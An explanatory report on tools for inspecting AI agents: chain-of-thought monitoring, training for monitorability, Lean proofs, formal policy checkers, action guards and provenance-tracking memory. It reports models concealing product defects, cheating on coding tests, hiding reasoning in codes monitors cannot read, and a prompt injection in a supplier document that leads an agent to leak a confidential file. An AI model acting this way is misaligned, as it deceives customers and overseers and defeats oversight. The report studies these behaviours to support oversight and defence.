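The kind of question made more difference than the kind of reasoning. When the hint changed the answer to a maths question, the model contradicted its own working 79% of the time, for instance by calculating one number and then answering with another. In the other maths cases, it did so only 4% of the time. Everyday questions allow more than one plausible line of reasoning, so the model could usually write something that supported the hinted answer, leaving readers little evidence of the hint's influence.

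This is evidence that oversight is possible without the text, at least for a model with a billion parameters and a habit that researchers trained into it. But an inspector gets less from activations than the scores suggest, because the monitor that read them had learned to detect only one behaviour from labelled examples, and it returned a number without an explanation. Someone reading text can notice a problem that nobody had thought to train a detector for.

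### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers have mostly tried to protect chains of thought by leaving them alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training to make the reasoning more informative. This stage rewards reasoning that helps predict what the model does next. It doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor.

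For each prompt, the method samples several chains of thought, each with its output, and calculates:

reward = [log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ output length

Suppose the shop's agent handles the same complaint four times and refuses a refund once. If a refusal is 80% likely given the reasoning that led to it, and 40% likely on average across all four chains of reasoning, the part in brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.69. If a refusal is equally likely given each of the four chains, the part in brackets is zero, because knowing which chain the agent wrote doesn't help predict whether it will refuse.

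Training concentrates on the least informative chains of reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by writing its reasoning in a code that predicts its actions perfectly but that people can't understand.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models after other training had damaged their reasoning. One was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to conceal product defects. It denied a defect in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 40% of those denials. After the new training, it denied a defect in 25% of those conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

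The monitor caught 37% of a small coding model's cheating on tests, up from 1%, while false alarms rose only from 3% to 4%. The model also cheated in 27% of cases instead of 86%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection only to 4%, so length can't explain the improvement. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

When developers want short reasoning, the method makes it somewhat longer. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less, which made its reasoning less complete. They then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, they recovered only 24%.

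These results suggest that some of the recent decline comes from how developers train models, and that developers could reverse that part. But the method can't make a model need its written reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the gains would last through further training as models become able to do more without writing. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would also take a lot of computation, because it has to score alternative chains of thought as the agent works.

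## What does a machine-checked proof tell an inspector?

If every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, even if the agent found the proof by luck or copied it. An inspector therefore doesn't have to ask whether the proof reflects what the model really did, as they would with a chain of thought. But most inspectors have a much broader question in mind than whether a theorem is true.

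### Why a small checker is enough

A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs have bugs. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn found a way to deal with this problem in Automath, a system he worked on from 1967 until the end of the 1970s. Asperti and Avigad write in *Zen and the art of formalisation* (2011) that most later systems share Automath's architecture.

To check a formal proof, a program only has to compare each step with a short list of rules. One rule, for example, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) fits the rules of ordinary logic into one small table. The program can be short enough for a logician to read in full, even if the proofs it checks fill several megabytes. Anyone who still has doubts can run the same proof through a different checker. A system that allows this satisfies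 what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion.

LCF, which the computer scientist Robin Milner began in 1972, got similar protection in another way. Its users could write their own tactics to do part of a proof automatically. In the version Milner's group later built at Edinburgh, only the built-in rules of logic could create an object of the type "theorem", so a faulty tactic might fail or run forever, but it couldn't produce a false theorem. Researchers call the small trusted part of such a system its kernel. Lean's kernel checks the complete proof that Lean's tactics produce.

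An AI system that writes Lean is in the same position as an LCF tactic. A sound kernel rejects any false step it writes, whether the step is a mistake or an attempt to deceive. To know whether the theorem is true, an inspector has to trust only the kernel, the axioms, the theorem's statement and the definitions that the statement uses. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can therefore skip nearly all of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

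A kernel can also have bugs. Proofs with millions of cases need a kernel that accepts some equations because a calculation confirms them, and this makes the kernel larger. Checking a result in a second proof assistant reduces the risk. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, July 2026) reports a check in the proof assistant Isabelle of an AI-assisted result that already had a Lean version, so a mistake would have had to go undetected in both.

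Human referees set a lower standard than this. Barendregt and Wiedijk recall that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, and that twelve specialists refereed the corrected one. The proof that classified the finite simple groups took about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid.

### The fall in cost

Formal proof used to take far too much work for routine use. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week, about ten times as long as writing the page. By 2014 an expert might formalise half a page to a page of substantial mathematics on a very good day.

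Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared the 2005 estimate with the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra spent on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper has 166 pages, and Cook supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook:

166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 hours

By this estimate, the AI was nearly 8,000 times faster. The comparison is very rough. The factor of 20 is a guess, and without it the ratio would be about 390. Cook also compares hours of human work with elapsed time for the AI, although many copies of GPT-6 Astra may have worked at once, and we can't infer the cost of the computation from the 17 hours. Even at the lower ratio, the AI did in less than a day what would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Cook has used AI to write formal proofs just to check a small blog post.

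### True theorems that mislead

When proofs are this easy to get, mistakes in the statement become a bigger part of the risk. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians would say there is no answer. By convention, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean. 5 − 7 also equals 0 if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, which start at 0. These conventions don't cause contradictions, because theorems that would fail when dividing by zero include the condition that the divisor isn't zero. They also save users from proving this every time they write a fraction.

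But they can badly mislead a reader who doesn't know about them. If someone asks whether any number has a reciprocal of 0, a mathematician will say no. In Lean, one can prove that such a number exists, because 0 is one. Or suppose someone formalises the shop's 30-day limit by subtracting the days since purchase from 30 and requiring that the result not be negative:

```
definition:  a return is in time if 30 - days >= 0
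theorem:     a return on day 45 is in time
check:       30 - 45 = 0 and 0 >= 0, so Lean accepts the proof
```

If the numbers can be negative, 30 − 45 is −15 and the theorem is false. With natural numbers, every return counts as in time, even one made after ten years. The proof is valid and the definition looks right at a glance. Writing the condition as "days <= 30" would have avoided the problem.

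A theorem is also worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. AI makes such mistakes more dangerous, since a system that searches for any proof Lean will accept may well find a loophole in a badly written statement before it finds a real proof.

### Auditing an AI's proof

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual test for a formal proof written by AI. Lean must accept the code, and the code must not add axioms or use "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap in a proof. Without the ban on new axioms, an author could assume the theorem instead of proving it.

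A program can run this test, but the test doesn't check whether the theorem's statement was translated correctly, so a person still has to read the statement and its definitions. Trying to prove something obvious, such as that a return on day 45 is late, also helps. Nobody could prove this with the faulty definition above, and the failure would lead an auditor to the mistake. Some changes to a statement are harmless, such as the generalization in the Lean version of the 2026 olympiad geometry problem.

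Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and found mismatches in the intermediate results. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of an equation's solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5. In another case, the Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a different bound, which is hard to compare with the one in the written proof.

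Despite these mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere is relying on something that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish.

They also show how a wrong argument can pass through this process without anyone noticing. They gave Astra the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof even though the original one was wrong.

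Bastounis and colleagues conclude that this kind of check may offer no confidence in the original written argument. That seems slightly too strong, because the check at least rules out a written proof of something false, but they are right that the paper still needs referees. AI can help with refereeing too. Astra found each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes, although confirming them by hand was slow. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, but people can still check a particular statement carefully.

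### What the proof leaves out

A formal proof certifies the theorem an agent produced but doesn't record how the agent produced it. For example, the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof can't help settle Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over his unpublished work, because the code would pass the check whichever side is right.

The proof also leaves out what the agents discarded. To learn what OpenAI's agents tried while attempting to prove the opposite result, an inspector would need their messages. Traces of discarded work do occasionally survive. Bastounis and colleagues noticed an estimate in the Lean code that the final theorem doesn't appear to use. It may be left over from an earlier attempt, but an inspector can't confirm that from the code alone.

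A valid proof also isn't evidence of a system's aims. If Astra had written a correct Lean proof while secretly doing maths in OpenAI's monitoring test, Lean would still have accepted it. This helps people who want to use mathematics from a system they don't trust, provided they accept only the theorem. The proof gives them no reason to trust the same system with a customer's money or to believe what it says about its own work.

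### Correct but not understood

People can also know that a result is true without understanding why. A recent example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial maps. These maps use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map always sends different points to different places when they are close enough together. The conjecture was that it must then do so however far apart the points are.

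On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. According to Ramos and colleagues, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It fits in three lines:

```
first output:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second output:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third output:   2x - 3x²y - x³z

(0, 0, -1/4), (1, -3/2, 13/2) and (-1, 3/2, 13/2)
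all go to (-1/4, 0, 0)
```

A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more variables.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but says that the map, presented this way, looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have well over a thousand nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. This imposes far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The check confirms that the terms cancel but doesn't explain why.

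The day after the announcement, Tao posted an explanation that removes most of the mystery. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points can go to the same place. But if the two polynomials have no root in common and their scale is fixed, slightly different pairs always give different cubics. The remaining step is to show that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

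The conjecture was still open for two variables. Understanding why the map works could be useful because it would probably help someone judge whether a similar example could exist in that case.

Formal proofs often provide little of this understanding. Barendregt and Wiedijk wrote in 2005 that a person could finish a formal proof before fully understanding it. They also printed a short proof, in the language of the proof assistant Coq, of a fact from first-year calculus: the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits. The proof is easy to verify, but they wrote that even a Coq specialist would need a computer to understand what was going on in it.

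STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives the reasons for its 2027 rules in *Explaining the New Policies*, which warns that AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they are studied. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their result or suggest what to try next, which would defeat much of the purpose of a conference. The committee also worried about the number of submissions. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

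STOC requires authors to put their names on their papers, which are public from the start, and to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides, but it can't give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits, so even a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness. STOC describes the rules as experiments. An author could rehearse a convincing talk with an AI's help, so a good video is weaker evidence of understanding than good answers to live questions would be.

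## Can formal tools check reasoning about everyday matters?

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, but a refund policy or a tax rule usually exists only in ordinary language, so somebody has to turn it into formulas before a program can check reasoning about it. Developers have used such formulas to check a model's written steps, to compare its answers with a policy, and to check an agent's actions before it takes them, regardless of its reasoning. Checks on actions have had the best results so far, probably because a tool call is already structured data and needs little translation.

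### Checking the steps one at a time

In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) tested a system that checks a finished chain of thought step by step. A language model turns each step into a formula, and the Z3 solver compares it with everything accepted so far. If the step follows, the system accepts it. If it contradicts what came before, the system records an error. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver checks the step again.

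One of their examples asks whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

```
step 1:  Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob
         premise from the question: the same facts

step 2:  Charlie is at most 18 in 2023
         premise from common sense: age <= year - birth year

step 3:  a child of 18 or under living with a parent qualifies
         premise from the document: the limit is "under 21"

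step 4:  Charlie qualifies
         follows from the steps above
```

An inspector gets a short list of premises to accept or reject, including one that the model never wrote down. But people can easily misjudge what a formula implies. If step 2 had said "at most 15", the solver would only have reported that the step lacked support, because the premise shown here allows a person who is at most 18 to also be at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction, but it would also need a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

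The researchers tested the system on ProofWriter, the artificial logic test, on biomedical questions using research abstracts as sources, and on questions about US tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did the translating. The last two columns below combine the reported pass rates with the accuracy of the answers.

| Test | All reasoning that passed | Passed, when the answer was right | Passed, when the answer was wrong |
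|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 56% | 11% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| Tax law | 15% | 17% | 10% |

Passing the check was good evidence that an answer was right on ProofWriter, but hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where wrong answers passed almost as often as right ones. Most of the right answers in medicine and tax law failed the check. Some of those failures may have been correct, because bad steps can lead to a right answer. These figures therefore don't give a false-alarm rate for individual steps.

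Revising the model's reasoning with the solver's feedback made it easier to check, raising pass rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, but changed accuracy by less than two points on every test. A model could produce the same result by writing a tidier justification for an answer it had already chosen. VeriCoT cannot detect this because it tests whether the steps follow logically, not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

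*Prove What You Can* (November 2026) also checks single derivations without requiring a translation of the whole problem. However, if the model's first verdict is a confident "true" or "false", the method returns it unchanged. This limits the solver's work but leaves confident mistakes uncorrected, and those are the mistakes an inspector most needs help with.

Valid conclusions can also mislead people. If a shop refunded every customer, it follows that "some customers got refunds", but most people who read that statement would assume that others did not. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that logic-based checkers will systematically miss misleading claims. They suggest having a language model read the solver's conclusions, because language models tend to draw the same unwarranted inferences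 as people.

### Checking answers against a policy

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to companies that run chatbots. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) explains how it works. A language model turns the company's policy document into formal rules, which the company's experts can correct. Later, when the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into formulas. A solver checks whether the translations agree, and by default all three must. It then reports whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or could be true or false depending on facts nobody mentioned.

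In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation agrees:

($50 × 0.75 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75

But the policy also lets visitors who accept a smaller discount of 25% pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit. The solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits can get in for about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer. These are old models, but the example shows that a solver is good at finding combinations of rules that a reader overlooks.

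An and colleagues tested the service on 377 correct answers about policy documents and 186 that a checker shouldn't approve. They made most of the bad answers by removing or changing conditions in correct ones. They ran every case three times, and nobody corrected the formal rules before the test.

| Method | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| LINC | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AWS, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
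| AWS, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

The service rarely approved a bad answer, but it failed to approve 85% of the good ones. An and colleagues emphasise its "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

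Customers could easily get a different impression from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In An and colleagues' test, accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

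They reply that an unapproved answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. This approach may suit a bank, where one wrong promise can be expensive, but a person would still have to handle more than half the answers.

An approved answer can still be wrong if the policy can't represent a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

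### Thirty rules at 98% each

Suppose a policy has 30 rules, a model translates each one correctly with probability 0.98, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one rule is mistranslated is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

Suppose three models translate every rule, and a person correctly resolves any disagreement. If the models' mistakes are independent, all three would be wrong about the same rule less than once in 100,000 rules, and the person would have to check fewer than two of the 30 on average. But if half of the mistakes come from wording that misleads every model in the same way, the models would agree on a wrong translation for 1% of the rules. A person who reads every rule can find some of those, and the table assumes that such a reader catches 90% of the mistakes.

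| Procedure | Chance that all 30 rules are right |
|---|---|
| One translation | 55% |
| Three translations, independent mistakes, a person resolves disagreements | Over 99.9% |
| Three translations, half of the mistakes shared, a person resolves disagreements | 74% |
| One translation, a person reads every rule | 94% |
| Three translations, half of the mistakes shared, a person reads every rule | 97% |

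Under these assumptions, a careful reader is more useful than two extra translations, because the reader also looks at the rules the models agree on.

The AWS results suggest that shared mistakes are common. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the share of bad answers that were wrongly approved from 4.8% to 1.8%. If the mistakes had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.01%. One likely reason is that all three translations used the same uncorrected policy rules, and translating an answer again doesn't fix errors in the rules.

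An and colleagues also had a person correct the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. On 62 test items, the checker then approved 45.5% of good answers, up from 25%, and no bad answers, down from two. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the answers were bad, which is too few to provide much evidence about rare mistakes. A checker that wrongly approved 10% of bad answers would still approve none of the 18 about 15% of the time.

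Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim, and translating it again can't determine what the airline meant. Another problem came from the automatic translation. The policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions such as denied boarding. The translation missed that these were exceptions and produced rules that contradicted each other.

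*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that only the user knows the intended meaning, so no program can check a formula against it. Ambiguity is also common in benchmarks for translating text into formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system that translates requirements into a logic for the order of events, removed 48% of the data from existing benchmarks because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. The system then reached 96% and 100% on the two strictest sets, but real policies contain the kind of text that was removed.

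Disagreement between translations is still a useful warning. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used repeated translation to find hidden ambiguity in requirements for medical devices. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a model translate Texas laws into logic, back into English and into logic again, then used a formal tool to compare the two formulas. Even after repairs, the rules that failed this comparison had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. But a rule that passes may still be wrong if the first translation misreads it and the later ones preserve the mistake.

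Another approach accepts that the translation may be wrong and controls the direction of the mistake. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) collects several candidate formulas and uses a solver to arrange them from strict to loose. A language model then judges whether each step towards a looser formula stays within what the text requires. The search stops at the first step the model rejects. If it stops too early, the resulting formula is only stricter than necessary.

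The two readings of the refund rule show how this helps. One applies the 30-day limit to every item, and the other exempts defective ones. Any refund allowed under the strict reading is also allowed under the loose one, so an agent that follows the strict reading never pays a refund the shop didn't intend, whichever reading is correct. This makes the strict reading safe for the shop, but the agent may turn away a customer who was entitled to a refund for a defective kettle.

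Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 20 security requirements, with experts as judges. It never chose a formula that was too loose, whereas picking the most common translation led to five such formulas. On a further 152 requirements, they found three unsafe choices. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

### Guards on actions

A guard is a program that examines each tool call before the scaffold carries it out. It works the same way whether or not the agent's reasoning is faithful, and even if the agent produces no reasoning.

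Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing guards. Each rule names an event, a condition to check, and what to do if the condition holds. A rule for a shop might look like this:

```
when:   the agent is about to pay a refund
check:  the purchase was more than 30 days ago
then:   stop, and ask a member of staff
```

The language was tested on a simulated household robot. Without guards, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the rules came from descriptions of the same kinds of risk used in the test, so a robot in a real kitchen would meet dangers that no rule covers. For instance, the rule that stops the robot from pouring water on a laptop relies on a list of things that may get wet.

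On a test of risky programs, the guards flagged 333, and the researchers let 58 of them run after judging them harmless. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and, for the robot, 71% of the hazards.

In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) do the harder job of extracting rules from long policy documents and enforcing them on agents that use websites. Their guard looks up the rules relevant to an action and uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition holds. It then weighs the rules to estimate whether the action is safe. It was correct about 91% of the time and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe behaviour. GPT-4o, given the same policy and asked directly, was correct about 75% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

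ShieldAgent also helped a working agent follow policies, but not reliably. On a shopping site, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 47% to 65%, and on GitLab, a site for managing code, it rose from 23% to 51%. These percentages leave out tasks the agent failed, so they don't show how many more tasks it failed because of ShieldAgent.

A guard can look effective because it blocks too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automatically translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had written guards by hand for 23 of those rules, and these guards eliminated violations of the 23. The automatic translation covered more of the policy, but in replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, it blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change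 a record.

Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the policy requires the agent to get confirmation before every change. An agent working with the guard could also respond to a block by asking for confirmation, which isn't possible in a recording. But the study didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish, and Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict rules lead developers to switch off the protection.

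Many attacks are hard to recognise from a single tool call. An agent might read a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, open a confidential file, and then email the file's contents to a stranger, although sending an email is normally harmless. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), therefore records which earlier events could have influenced each action. It marks anything that depends on an untrusted document as tainted and anything that depends on a confidential file as secret, and passes both marks on to later events. A single rule then blocks any email to an outside recipient that carries both marks.

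FORGE can guarantee that no action breaks the written policy, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. This holds only if every action goes through the guard, the recorded facts are accurate, and the policy matches what the user wants. For an inspector, this guarantee is often better than a chain of thought. If the order dates are right, the shop could be certain that its agent never paid a refund after day 30 without approval, even if it knew nothing about how the agent reasoned.

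### Proving that an agent is safe

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from a list of forbidden tool calls to an agent's effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
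- a verifier, which shows that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, with certainty or with a stated probability.

Suppose an agent controls a building's heating, and its specification forbids any room from falling below 16 °C. In its world model, a room with the heating off loses between 0.5 and 2 °C an hour. If a room is at 19 °C, the verifier can approve an hour without heating, because the temperature will be at least 17 °C. It must reject two hours, because the room could reach 15 °C, even though it will probably stay warmer. Dalrymple and colleagues want an uncertain world model to err on the side of caution in this way.

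In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a broader proposal, arguing that provable compliance is the only dependable way to control an AI much more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. The AI itself could do the difficult work of writing programs and proving that they meet human requirements. People would need to trust only a small proof checker, as with Lean's kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted computer chips and other hardware that would not run without the required proof.

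Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. It would have no goals of its own. It would generate explicit hypotheses that explain what it has observed, give each a probability, and answer questions by averaging over them. One use would be as a guard that estimates how likely another agent's action is to cause harm. Suppose it gives 90% to a hypothesis on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to one on which the chance is 20%:

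0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021

If the limit is 1%, the guard blocks the action, even though the action is almost harmless under the most likely hypothesis. An inspector could see which hypothesis led to the decision and dispute it. But the decision rests on an estimate, not a proof, and the estimate could be badly wrong if the system never considers the right hypothesis.

By late 2026, researchers had built parts of these designs but could not offer anything close to a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. FORGE has a specification and a verifier, but its only model of the world is a record of past events and some facts about files and people, so it cannot predict what an email will lead to. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research plan. It argues that agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites early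 results on separate pieces of the problem. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't establish that a world model is safe to act on. Errors can also enter through the agent's observations, its memory, or the way it carries out a plan.

### The world outside the proof

The most serious objection is that nobody can write a good enough world model. One critic argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much. The heating agent has the same problem on a small scale. Its proof is valid but depends on an assumption about heat loss. If someone opens a window and the room loses four degrees in an hour, that assumption is false and the temperature will fall to 15 °C.

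Biology is a harder case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that guarantees about biological effects would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of our RNA does. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety and thinks that relying on it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

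A defender of provable safety accepted most of the critic's specific points but drew a different conclusion. The defender argued that formal methods have been rare because they took so much work, that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, and that more powerful adversaries would make them necessary. The prediction about easier proofs has held up very well in mathematics. But easier proofs don't supply facts about RNA or open windows, so the defender's argument answers the objection about the work required much better than the one about world models.

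Dalrymple and colleagues reply more directly that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It needs only enough detail for the property in question, and it can overstate the danger where knowledge is poor. This works for the heating agent, whose designers could assume that someone might open a window. But the verifier then rejects more plans that would have been fine, and for a question like "could this molecule harm anyone?" it might reject nearly everything.

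Specifying harm is just as difficult. A verifier needs a formal statement of what to prevent, and hardly anyone expects to write one that covers everything people mean by "safe". A shop can formally require approval for refunds above £500, but it has no obvious way to formalise "treat customers fairly". Supporters can reasonably reply that a guarantee against one serious harm is worth having even without a definition of all harm.

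Chip designers already work within these limits. They prove that small, critical parts are correct, and test the whole design with many random inputs because it is too complex to prove correct. In 2023 one team needed seven and a half hours of computing to prove that a circuit for dividing numbers was correct, even after splitting the problem into pieces. A company could do the same with an agent. It could prove that its payment software always enforces the spending limit, and use ordinary tests and human review to check whether the agent judges complaints sensibly.

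## Does structured memory make an agent easier to inspect?

A person reviewing how an agent handled a complaint needs to know what information the agent was working from. An outside store, unlike the model's weights, lets the reviewer read, correct or delete individual entries. The reviewer can also trace an entry's source and see when it changed, if the store records those details.

### Following an error back

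Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days, but its agent refuses one on day 20. The agent's memory contains these entries:

```
entry 12
  claim:   the refund period is 14 days
  source:  email from a kettle supplier, 3 June
  time:    3 June, 10:02
  author:  agent

entry 31
  claim:   order 4502 is too late for a refund
  source:  entry 12; order table (bought 20 May)
  time:    9 June, 15:40
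  author:  agent

entry 32
  claim:   refund refused for order 4502
  source:  entry 31
  time:    9 June, 15:41
  author:  agent
```

An inspector can start at the refusal, follow the sources back to entry 12, and open the email. The 14 days in the email is how long the shop has to return faulty stock to the supplier, and the agent mistook this for the shop's own refund period. The inspector can then find the other affected customers by searching for everything that cites entry 12. If the agent had only written "refund period is 14 days" in a page of notes, the inspector would have seen the mistake but would have had to guess where it came from.

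Sultan and colleagues' system stores each fact with its source text and timestamps. It marks a withdrawn fact as inactive but keeps it, so an inspector can still see what the agent used to believe. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues for also keeping the reason behind each claim and the version of the thing it describes.

Companion, a symbolic AI system from Northwestern University, can record a chain of sources, such as "file A says that user B said X". Nakos and Forbus acknowledge in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* that the system records when it stores a fact but not when it forgets one. An inspector therefore can't tell from its source records that a deleted fact was ever there.

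### Withdrawing a premise

Suppose an agent derived entry 31 in its memory from entry 12. Deleting entry 12 leaves entry 31 in place, now wrong, with nothing to show why. Truth maintenance is an AI method for this problem. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a system that stored every belief with its justification and, when a justification failed, withdrew the beliefs that depended on it. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions it rested on, so a program could hold both "too late, assuming 14 days" and "in time, assuming 30 days" without choosing between them.

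A belief may also have more than one justification. In an example from Nakos and Forbus, a file contains three facts, one of which also appears in a second file. Someone deletes two facts from the first file, including the shared one. When Companion reloads that file, it removes only the unshared fact from memory, because the second file still supports the other.

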